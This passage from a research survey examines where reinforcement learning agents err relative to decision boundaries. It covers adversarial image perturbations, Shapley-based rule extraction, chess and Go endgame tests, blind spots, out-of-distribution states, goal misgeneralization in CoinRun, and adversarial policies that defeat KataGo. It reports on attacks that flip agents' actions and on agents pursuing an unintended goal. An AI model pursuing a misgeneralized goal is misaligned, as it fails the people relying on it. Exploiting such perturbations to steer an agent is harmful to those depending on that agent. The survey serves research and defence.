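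A fragile decision can still be correct. In a game where a taxi fetches passengers, a trained agent on the passenger's square correctly picks the passenger up, and the region for that decision has 3 states, which differ only in the destination. The region should be small, because a pickup works only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place. In another state, a half-trained agent drove the wrong way and had a region of 1 state, while the fully trained agent drove the right way and had a region of 125.

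STACHE queries the policy once for each state in the region and each state just outside it. For large problems, a shorter version stops once it has queried every state at the distance where the first different action appears. Even this version needs many queries when the boundary is several steps away. With 20 numerical features, up to 40 states lie at distance 1, 800 at distance 2 and 10,680 at distance 3.

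Some of these states may also never arise. The taxi game has 500 combinations of features, but only 404 can occur in play, so the nearest change of action may be in a state the agent will never reach.

### The smallest change to an image

Atari agents typically see four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the smallest step is one shade up or down, there are 56,448 images at distance 1 and about 1.6 billion at distance 2, too many to check one by one. Access to the network helps because its gradient shows how the action scores respond to all the pixels at once.

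Let $D(x)$ be the difference between the score of the chosen action and that of a rival, for image $x$. If the scores were linear in the pixels, the nearest image at which the two actions tie would lie at distance

$$\frac{D(x)}{\lVert \nabla D(x) \rVert}$$

where the denominator is the steepest rate at which the difference changes. A score difference of 4 puts the tie at distance 4 if the rate is 1, but at only 0.1 if the rate is 40.

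Real networks are not linear, so a method called DeepFool moves to the estimated tie, recalculates and repeats until the action flips. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for an image that minimizes both the size of the change and a penalty for not yet having flipped the action. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) uses both methods, as well as a variant that runs for up to 300 rounds per image. The computation is manageable even for large images, but the search may miss the nearest flip, so the size of the change it finds is an upper limit on the distance.

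Testing with random noise can make a policy look much further from its boundary than it is, because the effect of a change depends heavily on its direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) uses changes so small that random noise of the same size hardly affects the agent's score in Atari games. Changes of that size generally do hurt the score when they point in directions where a search has found the boundary to be close.

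Korkmaz looks for directions that recur from state to state. For each state in ten episodes, the method computes the direction in pixel space along which the agent's preference for its current action weakens fastest. It then finds the single direction that best matches all of them, which is the leading eigenvector of

$$\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient in state *i*. The result has the same shape as a game screen, so it can serve as a picture. In *Pong* it highlights the strip in which the agent's paddle moves.

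A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the direction from one set of states fits another set. For a second run of the same agent, the score was 0.99 in *Freeway* but only 0.49 in *Pong*, so such a map can be unreliable even on unaltered images. Blurring the images lowered the scores to 0.27 in *Freeway* and 0.08 in *Pong*.

Korkmaz also examined agents trained to keep the same action when the image changes slightly. They still had sensitive directions, but in other parts of the screen. In *RoadRunner* and *Freeway*, their sensitivity also varied more from state to state than ordinary agents' sensitivity did.

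Sensitivity, though, resembles the denominator in the formula above rather than the distance itself. An agent with steep scores may still be far from a tie if the difference between those scores is large.

How the size of an image change is measured also matters. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compares changes tailored to the agent with changes that need no knowledge of it, such as blurring, rotation and shifts in brightness. The untailored changes reduced the agent's performance more, although they were smaller by a measure meant to track how different two images look. A slight rotation can alter thousands of pixels while leaving the scene looking much the same, so a search that keeps the total pixel change small would miss it.

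### Changes that a person can read

In an ordinary network, the smallest image change that flips the action may be invisible to a person, which makes it a poor explanation. To address this, Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, pick one of the network's outputs at random for each training example and add a penalty based on how strongly that output responds to the input. The trained agent then ignores faint noise, and image changes that flip its action tend to be meaningful to a person. The researchers call these changes adversarial explanations.

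In their illustration, the agent moves right to avoid an obstacle on its left. To make it move left, the search shifts the obstacle to the right, and to make it carry straight on, the search removes the obstacle. This suggests that the obstacle is what the agent responds to. The method requires special training, however, so it can't explain an agent that someone has already trained in the usual way. Woods and colleagues also give examples and no measurements of how often the pictures are right. (Other researchers use generative networks to draw such "counterfactual states" for Atari games, as Elashkin and Grumberg mention.)

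SILVER instead produces a rule that a person can read. Li, Siddique and Cao built it for simple tasks with two actions, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Atari games. SILVER relies on Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the input features. A feature's share is the change in the output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

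Qian and colleagues compress each game screen into 16 features and compute 16 Shapley values for each state they sample from 1,000 episodes. They group the states by these values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they pick the sampled state whose values are closest to the midpoint between the two cluster centres and treat it as a boundary point. This gives 36 boundary points for *MsPacman*, which has nine actions, and 153 for *RoadRunner*, which has 18. They then fit a decision tree or a regression to these points.

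Fitting the rule requires an action label for each boundary point. The original SILVER took the label from the clusters, assuming that states with similar Shapley values lead to the same action. This is reasonable with two actions, but when there are nine, a point midway between two clusters may be just as close to a third, and the agent may take an action there that matches neither of the two. The 2025 version therefore queries the agent at each boundary point and uses the action it chooses as the label.

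This corrects the labels but doesn't show that the agent's action changes near these states. They are midway between two kinds of explanation, but may not lie on the policy boundary. Querying the policy at a few neighbouring states would check whether the action changes.

The fitted rules also match the agents only loosely. In *RoadRunner*, one decision tree scored better than the agent it was fitted to but chose the same action in only 54.7 per cent of states, so it is a poor guide to the agent's boundaries. The rules are hard to read too, because the 16 features have no plain meaning. For example, the first split in one tree depends on whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283.

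Computing exact Shapley values for 16 features involves 65,536 combinations per state, and each extra feature doubles that number. This makes the computation infeasible for the original pixels, so the result depends on how well the 16 features describe the screen.

### Near by one measure, far by another

These methods measure distance in state features or in pixels. Two other measures are the action gap and the number of steps the agent would need, in actual play, to reach a state where its action changes. These two can disagree completely. Suppose two driving agents each make ten decisions a second, and both are acting correctly. One is waiting at a red light, and running it would lower its return by 10. The other is halfway along a ten-kilometre stretch of empty motorway where the left lane is better by 0.05.

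| Distance measured in | Waiting at the red light | Halfway along the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| State features | Near: only the colour of the light has to change | Far: 5,000 metres |
| Pixels | Near: the lamp covers a few pixels | Probably near: the road looks much the same all the way |
| Action value | Far: a gap of 10 | Near: a gap of 0.05 |
| Steps of play | Near: the light may change at the next step | Far: about 1,700 decisions at 30 metres a second |

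Pixel distance can also rank changes in the wrong order. Suppose the lamp covers 50 of the 28,224 numbers in the agent's input and each changes by half the brightness range. The Euclidean distance between the two images is then about 3.5. Brightening the whole scene by a tenth of the range gives a distance of about 17, although it should not change what the agent does.

In the taxi game, the distance to a boundary can differ depending on whether it is counted in changed features or in steps of play. Moving the passenger to another landmark changes one feature and flips the agent's action, so the boundary is one feature away. But in play, the taxi would have to pick up the passenger, drive to the other landmark and drop the passenger off, which takes several steps.

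Woods and colleagues instead define a "safety margin" as the number of random actions in a row that an agent can take before there is a reasonable chance of losing more reward than the user allows. This measures the distance to that loss, whether or not the agent's own choice of action changes along the way.

The action gap also needs care, because it can be computed from the agent's estimated values or from the true values, and the two results can differ widely. The first driving agent in the amber-light example goes at any distance up to 22 metres and stops beyond that. If it chooses by estimated values that vary smoothly with distance, its estimates for stopping and going are nearly equal at 22.5 metres, where it correctly stops. With cross traffic, the true gap there is 10.25. Someone without an oracle can compute only the estimated gap, and could wrongly conclude that the two actions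 are about equally good.

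## Do trained agents make more mistakes near the boundary?

In theory, an agent with accurate action values can make mistakes only where the action gap is small. Whether real agents behave this way depends on how accurate their values are, and many policies don't use values at all. To find out, we have to locate an agent's mistakes and measure how far they lie from a decision boundary.

### What a fair test needs

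The tester needs an oracle that gives the best action in every state, and preferably the value of every action.

The tester then groups the states by distance from the boundary and works out each group's error rate. The share of mistakes that lie near the boundary isn't enough to show that mistakes are more likely there. If 80 per cent of all states lie near the boundary, an agent that erred at random would make about 80 per cent of its mistakes there.

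A test needs to report results separately for the policy boundary and the indifference boundary, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, the island agent wrongly goes between 60 and 65 metres. Its action therefore changes at 20, 60 and 65 metres, while the best action changes only at 20. Suppose the tester checks all distances from 0 to 80 metres.

| Boundary | Error rate within 2.5 m of it | Error rate elsewhere |
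|---|---|---|
| Indifference boundary | 0% | 7% |
| Policy boundary | 33% | 0% |

A tester who measured only the distance to the policy boundary would report that mistakes are more common near the boundary, but measuring only the distance to the indifference boundary would lead to the opposite conclusion.

An error rate that counts every state once gives rare states as much weight as common ones. The return lost depends on how often the agent visits each state, so the tester should also calculate an error rate weighted by visits. Agents also learn little about states they seldom met in training. If those states happen to have small gaps, a tester could blame the gap for mistakes caused by too little training. Comparing states that were visited about equally often in training but have different gaps would separate the two causes.

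The comparison should include the average decision loss in each group as well as the error rate, because the group with fewer errors can have the higher average loss. If the agent errs in 20 per cent of the states near the boundary and loses 0.1 each time, the average loss there is 0.02 per decision. If it errs in only 1 per cent of the states further away but loses 10 each time, the average loss there is 0.1 per decision, five times as high.

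### Stock orders and queues

Pokou's June 2026 study comes closest to such a test. He computed the best action and the action gap in every state of 11 environments.

Seven of them are inventory problems. The state is the number of items in stock (0 to 32) and a demand level (0 to 24). The agent orders 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 items and pays for ordering, storage and unmet demand. The variants differ in how demand depends on the demand level and in how noisy demand is. The other four are queueing problems, in which the agent observes the queue length and current arrival rate and decides whether to admit the next arrival.

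Pokou compared four classifiers, all trained on the optimal actions, with three reinforcement learning methods that estimate action values. Tabular Q-learning stores one number for each combination of state and action and adjusts it after each step. Double Q-learning keeps two such tables, which reduces overestimation. Fitted Q iteration repeatedly fits a regression model, here a collection of decision trees, to updated value estimates. The table gives averages over the variants and 15 runs with different random seeds. The value gap is Pokou's measure of lost return, based on the decision losses.

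| Method | Inventory: wrong actions | Inventory: value gap | Queue: wrong actions | Queue: value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 4.1% | 0.099 | 1.5% | 0.030 |
| Neural classifier | 1.2% | 0.008 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| Margin-aware classifier | 0.8% | 0.010 | 0.03% | 0.001 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 1.0% | 0.015 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Fitted Q iteration | 21% | 1.144 | 12.5% | 2.303 |
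| Double Q-learning | 62% | 24.9 | 12.5% | 2.303 |
| Tabular Q-learning | 61% | 24.6 | 13.2% | 2.928 |

Pokou then grouped the states by action gap and calculated the error rate in each group. The classifiers made most of their mistakes at small gaps. The three reinforcement learning methods had higher error rates over a wider range of gaps.

The value gaps fit this pattern. Dividing the value gap by the share of wrong actions gives a rough estimate of the value lost per mistake. In the inventory problems, the result is between 0.7 and 2.4 for the classifiers, 5.4 for fitted Q iteration and about 40 for the two forms of Q-learning. So the Q-learning agents were wrong far more often, and their typical mistake also lost much more value.

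The result for the classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks. They never had to discover which actions were good, since Pokou gave them the answers, and they had probably seen nearly all of them. An inventory problem has only 825 states, and the largest training set had 6,400 labelled samples, so many states must have appeared several times. Pokou doesn't say how he drew the samples. If he drew them evenly at random, fewer than one state in the whole grid would be missing on average. (The nearest-neighbour classifier's 1 per cent error hints that a few more were missing, because a rule that gives most weight to the closest stored example should normally reproduce any answer it has stored.)

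The classifiers show where a simplified copy of known answers differs from the original. The linear classifier has 15 adjustable numbers to describe up to five regions. Its borders have to be straight, so it makes mistakes where the true border bends. Such mistakes naturally lie near the border, and their location tells us little about states for which an agent has never seen the right answer.

The reinforcement learning methods did have to work out good actions for themselves, but they may have had too little training. The Q-learning agents were wrong in about 62 per cent of states, while an agent that picked one of the five order sizes at random would be wrong in about 80 per cent. Tabular Q-learning had to learn 4,125 values in about 0.13 seconds of training. It converges to the exact solution if it tries every action in every state often enough and uses suitable step sizes, so its high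 error rate reflects the training it received. Pokou reports that these methods improved much less than the classifiers over the range of training he tried, but he doesn't show what happens after much longer training.

In the queueing problems, fitted Q iteration and double Q-learning ended with almost the same error rate and the same value gap. That could happen if both had learned the same crude rule, such as admitting every arrival. Their mistakes would then fill the whole region where turning arrivals away is better, including states away from the boundary.

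Mistakes over a wide range of gaps don't contradict the theory, because an agent with large value errors can make mistakes even at large gaps. The evidence doesn't yet include a well-trained reinforcement learning agent. If such an agent's remaining mistakes clustered at small gaps, that would support the guess that mistakes gather near the boundary.

The study also leaves out several parts of a fair test. It counts every grid state once, regardless of how often the agent visits it, and doesn't separate rare states from common ones. It measures distance to the indifference boundary by the action gap, but doesn't measure distance to the policy boundary. It is a preprint by a single author, and all its problems have only two state variables. Pokou limits his conclusions to structured problems that a computer can solve exactly.

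### Chess and Go against perfect play

Solved games allow a harder test because the moves of large neural networks can be checked against exact answers. In chess, endgame tablebases list the outcome of every legal move under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used such tables to study the mistakes of human players, and researchers at the University of Alberta have since done the same with programs.

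Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The full program also searches ahead by simulating lines of play. The researchers used positions in which some legal moves lead to a worse outcome than others, and counted a mistake whenever the chosen move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

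The study covered six endgames with four pieces, which contain 20.6 million such positions. A network from early in training chose a wrong move in 10 per cent of them, and a strong network did so in 0.23 per cent. With a search of 400 simulations per move, the strong network chose a wrong move in 714 positions, or about one in 29,000.

Each of these mistakes lost at least half a point in true value. A chess game has only three results, usually scored as 1, ½ and 0, so two moves are either equally good or at least half a point apart. An agent that chose moves by their estimated values would have to misjudge at least one of the two moves by at least a quarter of a point to make such a mistake. The strong network on its own still made 47,581 of them. Chess scored this way therefore can't show whether errors become more frequent as the gap shrinks towards zero, but these mistakes show that a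 strong network can err where the gap is large.

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by "decision depth" instead. In a won position, this is the number of single moves until checkmate under best play. In a drawn position, it is the longest the game could last after a losing move. Decision depth measures how far ahead the consequences lie, not how close the moves are in value. With search, Leela erred only at the higher depths, but among those depths the error rate had no simple relation to depth.

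Without search, however, the network's accuracy depended more on the number of positions at each depth than on the depth itself, as Haque (2021) found in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis that extends the paper of the same name. The network erred more often at depths with few positions, even when the win or loss was only a few moves away. This relation disappeared with search.

The number of positions in a table is only a stand-in for how often they came up in Leela's training, and Haque and colleagues left measuring that frequency for future work. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) has more direct evidence from programs built on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that Leela imitates. Those programs' estimates of game outcomes improved first for the most common states and later for rarer ones. The paper also notes that a state's frequency in Connect Four is related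 to how many turns the players have taken. To isolate the effect of the action gap, a tester would therefore need to compare positions that are equally common and from the same stage of the game.

Some of Leela's mistakes were close to its policy boundary. In one position with a queen on each side, the network gave a drawing move 10.7 per cent probability and the winning move 9.7 per cent. In a pawn-against-rook position, it gave 32 per cent to a king move that only draws, and about 28 per cent to each of two king moves that win. A small change in its output would have corrected either decision, although a win is worth half a point more than a draw. Search found the winning queen move after a few simulations but needed about 12,000 to find a winning king move. Haque and colleagues picked these positions because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how common mistakes so close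 to the boundary are. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a contrary example, in which Leela's network gave 50.4 per cent to a losing move in a won position.

If the indifference boundary alone determined where mistakes fall, different programs should go wrong in much the same positions, because that boundary belongs to the game. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela's network with that of Stockfish, another leading chess program. One of their endgames pits a queen and rook against a single pawn. Their counts for won positions imply these error rates:

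| Program, without search | White attacks the pawn | The pawn is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.39% | 0.08% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 1.0% | 1.3% |

When White was attacking the pawn, Stockfish erred about five times as often and Leela slightly less often. The positions and move values were the same for both, so the difference must come from what each network had learned.

Go is better suited to studying close calls, because players can win by anything from half a point to dozens of points. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. They checked whether each move preserved the best possible result and, separately, whether it had the highest "incentive", a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves the position.

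| KataGo's strong network, without search | Positions | Preserved the best result | Had the highest incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of perfect play from nine puzzles | 125 | 92.6% | 82.4% |
| Variations of one further puzzle | 345 | 100% | 72.8% |

In these positions, one incentive is higher than all the others. In the 345 variations, KataGo always kept the best result, but more than a quarter of the time it chose a move without the highest incentive. A move with a lower incentive can still lead to the best possible result under perfect play, so those choices weren't wrong decisions.

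KataGo also made mistakes that did change the result. Husna and Müller found some in simple endgames with long corridors of similar values, where the network often preferred a capture worth slightly less than the best move. Perfect play wins the original puzzles by only half a point, so a small loss in points can turn a win into a loss. Such a mistake is close to the indifference boundary if value is measured in points, but as far from it as possible if value is measured by whether the agent wins.

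This is the best support from solved games for the idea that agents confuse actions of similar value, but it rests on little data. The positions come from a few puzzles, and successive positions in one line of play resemble each other. Husna and Müller also say that their experiments weren't detailed enough to explain fully why KataGo misses the moves with the highest incentive.

Connect Four could support a more direct test. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses a perfect solver that gives every move an exact score. Wins have positive scores, draws zero and losses negative ones, and faster wins score higher. With seven discs on the usual board of seven columns and six rows, for example, an immediate win scores

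$$\frac{7 \times 6 + 1 - 7}{2} = 18$$

and a win one turn later scores 17. A tester could use these scores to calculate the gap in each position and then check how a network's error rate changes with it. The network's training would have to reward fast wins too, or else a slow win would be just as good for it as a fast one.

None of these chess, Go and Connect Four studies measures how a network's error rate varies with action gap or distance from a boundary. They therefore don't directly test whether a large deep agent makes more mistakes near a boundary, and Pokou's small grids can't substitute for such a test.

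### States that defeat many systems

We can also learn where mistakes occur by checking whether different systems fail in the same states. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman checked this in October 2026 using 17 fast systems that choose the next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. The tasks include household chores in a text-based simulator, cooking games and customer service. Most of the systems are language models that their developers adapted for making choices, not agents trained by reinforcement learning on these tasks.

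In each state, the researchers also asked the system factual questions, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had succeeded. They then looked at cases where a system answered all of these correctly but still chose the wrong action. The 14 systems with accuracy above 50 per cent made 53,382 such errors.

Of these errors, 56 per cent fell on states where at least seven of the 14 systems failed in this way. To see what chance would produce, Li and colleagues shuffled each system's errors among the states within each benchmark category, and the share dropped to 16 per cent. All 14 systems failed on the same 141 states, whereas none would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model tested for comparison, chose correctly in 88 per cent of all states but in only 40 per cent of those 141.

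Some of this overlap may arise because six of the 14 systems are versions of one language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and probably inherited its weaknesses. This can't fully explain the 141 states, since the other eight systems failed there too.

The overlap shows that errors cluster in particular states, but not that those states lie near a boundary. A state can also be hard because it contains something misleading. Li and colleagues showed this with artificial tasks in which a system had to apply the first rule on a list whose condition held. The states also contained irrelevant facts, each of which made some other action tempting. Removing these facts changed neither the correct action nor the rule that made it correct, but it raised the accuracy of one system, Clef, from about 59 to 92 per cent. Distraction therefore caused many of Clef's mistakes, and it can do so even when the right and wrong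 actions aren't close in value.

The size of the mistakes gives a slightly better clue about the indifference boundary. In three of the simulators, Li and colleagues calculated how many steps each wrong action added to the shortest way of finishing the task. Most mistakes added at most one step in the household simulator (86 to 90 per cent) and in the cooking games (77 to 84 per cent). In BabyAI, a game of moving through rooms and handling objects, the figure was 42 to 56 per cent.

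Many of the chosen actions were therefore nearly as good as the best one. But if most of the available wrong actions are only one step worse than the best, an agent choosing among them at random would also make mostly small mistakes. To show that systems err more often at small gaps, one would have to compare how many steps their chosen actions lose with how many the other available actions would lose, and compare error rates between states with small and large gaps.

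Depending on the system and simulator, between 5 and 42 per cent of the actions marked wrong were actually optimal, because the answer key left out some of the best actions. For GPT-6.1 in the cooking games, the figure was 96 per cent among actions marked wrong after it had answered the factual questions correctly. The states where this happened lie exactly on the indifference boundary, so an incomplete answer key can create a cluster of apparent errors there.

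The probabilities that each fast system gives to the actions on its list also provide indirect evidence about the policy boundary. On the artificial tasks, a commercial system called JEV chose correctly in 79.1 per cent of states. When the researchers asked JEV again with its own answers to the factual questions included, its accuracy rose to 96.8 per cent. Asking again only when its first choice had a probability below 0.7 raised accuracy to 93.2 per cent. This achieved about four-fifths of the improvement with a second request in only 38 per cent of states. The mistakes that JEV could correct were therefore concentrated in states where it had given other actions a substantial probability.

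The same can't be true of Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate of the fast systems. On the benchmark's test decisions, it gave its chosen action an average probability of 0.98 but was right only 79 per cent of the time. Even if it gave every correct choice a probability of 1, its wrong choices would still have averaged about 0.9.

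## Which mistakes happen where the agent is far from any boundary?

Gemma-4-31B gave nearly all the probability to one action even when that action was wrong, so these mistakes don't seem to lie near a decision boundary. An agent can make confident mistakes because its input leaves out something important, because the state is unlike any it saw in training, or because it learned the wrong goal. A trained opponent can also steer it into positions that it badly misjudges. A search along the policy boundary could miss all of these mistakes.

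### Two situations with the same input

Suppose a driving agent learned in a simulator without ambulances, and its input represents an ambulance and a large white van identically. It should pull over for the ambulance and drive on for the van, but it has to do the same thing for both. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses an example like this to define a blind spot as an observation for which the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces it.

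More training would not necessarily help. Suppose the agent cannot tell an ambulance from a van, and one in a hundred such vehicles is an ambulance. Driving on incurs a loss of 10 if the vehicle is an ambulance, and pulling over incurs a loss of 1 if it is a van. The average loss is then 0.10 for driving on and 0.99 for pulling over, so an agent that had learned perfectly from real traffic would prefer driving on by 0.89. That would be the right choice given its input, but when the vehicle is an ambulance, an oracle that can recognize it would still record a wrong decision with a loss of 10.

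The van and the ambulance give the agent the same input, so the estimated action gap, the distance to the policy boundary and the entropy (a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions) are identical for both. Comparing several networks that receive this input can't separate the two either, and a novelty detector is unlikely to flag what looks like an ordinary van. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same objection to uncertainty estimates and novelty detection. The remaining option is an outside judge with information that the agent's input lacks.

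Ramakrishnan's team used such a judge to train a second model that predicts where the blind spots are, and tried it in two simple games. In Catcher, the agent learns to move a paddle under falling fruit. The changed version also contains bad fruit, with a penalty of 100 for being directly under it, but the agent's input gives only positions. In Flappy Bird, the agent learns to fly high and swoop down between pipes. The changed version has copper pipes, where flying high brings a penalty of 100, but the input doesn't include the pipes' material.

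The oracle could correct the agent by stopping it before an unacceptable action, or demonstrate the task while the agent compared the oracle's actions with its own. Demonstrations are usually easier to collect, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, because both actions may be acceptable. In another variant, the oracle reviewed the mismatches after demonstrating.

The labels are hard to interpret even when the oracle never errs. The oracle may approve of driving on the first nine times the agent gets an observation, but the tenth vehicle may still be an ambulance. If the oracle corrects the agent once in ten times, a majority vote would label the observation safe, although that one correction proves that the observation is a blind spot.

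The researchers therefore used the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It starts with a rough probability that each observation is a blind spot, based on its labels. From these probabilities, it estimates how common blind spots are and how often safe and unsafe observations receive each label. It then uses those estimates to update the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing. Suppose 20 per cent of observations are blind spots and each label has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a blind spot. After ten "safe" labels, the probability that an observation is a blind spot falls from 20 to 8 per cent.

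Blind spots were also rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by labeling everything safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the blind-spot examples until both classes were equally common, then trained a collection of decision trees on the balanced data. They used held-out data to set the threshold so that the classifier flagged about as many blind spots as Dawid-Skene had estimated.

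During play, the agent queried the oracle for the best action whenever the classifier flagged its observation. The table gives the results for Flappy Bird with a lenient oracle, which rejected only the more harmful actions.

| Source of the blind-spot model | Reward | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, all mismatches counted | −186 | 23% |
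| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| None, always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections removed more than half of the loss with few requests. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help. The oracle flew low, where the agent's own action was still acceptable, so the model learned little about the states that the agent reaches by flying high. Corrections also provide no data on the worst states, because the oracle stops the agent before it reaches them. In Catcher, the researchers compensated by estimating where the agent would have gone next and labelling those states as unacceptable too.

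A better classifier didn't always lead to better play. In one Catcher experiment, the demonstrating oracle chose at random among acceptable actions instead of always taking the best one. The classifier ranked a blind spot above a safe observation 96 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent. But the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, so the threshold was too high. The agent asked for help in 15 per cent of steps instead of 29, and its reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7.

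The approach assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe. If ambulances are usually large and white, the model can learn to flag large white vehicles, but the agent will then also ask for help with many vans.

### States unlike those in training

An agent can also have all the relevant information and still make a mistake because it has never encountered a similar state. In a common type of network, the scores for actions change linearly along any direction once the state is far enough from the training data. The difference between two actions' scores therefore usually grows with distance, even if the lower-scoring action is the better one.

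Suppose a driving agent was trained at temperatures between 5 and 30 degrees, and each degree of cooling raises its score for hard braking by 0.2 relative to gentle braking. The two scores are equal at 15 degrees. At 5 degrees they differ by 2, which a softmax converts into an 88 per cent preference for hard braking. At −15 degrees they differ by 6, and the preference is 99.8 per cent. If the road is icy at −15 degrees and hard braking makes the car skid, the agent's most confident choice is a mistake. Judged by the estimated gap, the entropy or the distance to the policy boundary, the decision would still look safer at −15 degrees than at 5.

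A novelty detector could flag −15 degrees as outside the training range. Engineers could also use an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually with different random starting weights and sometimes with different samples of the data. Training pushes the networks towards similar answers where data are plentiful, but their answers can differ elsewhere. At 10 degrees, five networks might all favour hard braking by a margin of about 1. At −15 degrees, the margins might be 6, 4, 2, −1 and −3, so two of the five would brake gently. The average still favours hard braking, but the spread is a reason to slow down or ask for help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention a robot that drives slowly where its estimated uncertainty is high and faster where it is low.

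Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement, though. Networks with the same design and training data may extend the same trend beyond that data and all be wrong. An ensemble can show that the data don't determine an answer only if its networks happen to give different answers.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Sometimes an agent copes well with a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places instead, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

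They found the same pattern in two other agents. One that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Another, which earned rewards only for opening chests, kept collecting keys even when there were no chests to open with them.

The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. Across 950 screen images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different wrong goals. Their disagreement could in principle serve as a warning, but here it became apparent only after the agent had missed the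 coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested other warning signals. They trained a helper agent on levels with randomly placed coins. When the original agent played such levels, the helper chose the action whenever a warning signal crossed a threshold. Five of the signals came from the original agent's action scores or probabilities, including the entropy and the highest probability. The researchers also tested a novelty detector that flagged unusual images or unusual activity in a late layer of the original agent's network.

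All of these did better than no help, but so did asking at random. With the same number of requests, random asking did significantly better than the five action-based signals and about as well as the novelty detector. The action-based signals mostly triggered requests at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the helper could step in earlier. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the novelty detector worked poorly on raw images because the coin takes up so few pixels.

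To find out how much better a signal could be, they trained two further models on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. This wouldn't be possible in most real applications, but both models did far better than every other method. With the model that received the raw image, the agent asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. With the model that received the agent's internal features, it asked in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without one, and tended to ask near ledges.

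Trinh and colleagues take this to mean that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. If so, the failure resembles a blind spot, except that the agent receives the information and its network discards it. The evidence is indirect. Many coins were on ledges, so asking near ledges was a good strategy on these levels anyway. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if it had ignored the coin completely.

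The true action gap doesn't reveal these mistakes either. Suppose the coin is worth 10, γ is 0.999 and the agent can turn round at any time. One step in the wrong direction followed by perfect play delays the coin by two steps, which reduces the return by 10 × (1 − 0.999²), or about 0.02. The agent loses the full 10 because it repeats the mistake until time runs out. Each of these decisions is close to the indifference boundary when measured by true value, even if the agent strongly prefers the wrong action.

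More varied training was a better remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. But the designers have to know which feature to vary. In the maze with the two coloured objects, they would have had to realize that colour and shape might vary independently.

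### Positions found by a trained opponent

An opponent that trains against a network can learn to find its weak points, even if it has very few. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to do this against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program played many games against the copy, learned only from its own moves, and queried KataGo's network to predict replies. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

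The resulting adversary leads KataGo into building a large circular group of stones, then captures it. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans, the adversary won 97 per cent of games. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. But it loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a stronger Go player in general.

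In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. High confidence in winning doesn't imply a strong preference for one move. If every sensible move appears to win with 99 per cent probability, the estimated gaps between moves are tiny, as they are in any nearly won game. A small estimated gap therefore wouldn't distinguish a position with a doomed group from a harmless endgame. If one move still saves the game and the others lose it, the true gap between that move and the others is as large as it can be.

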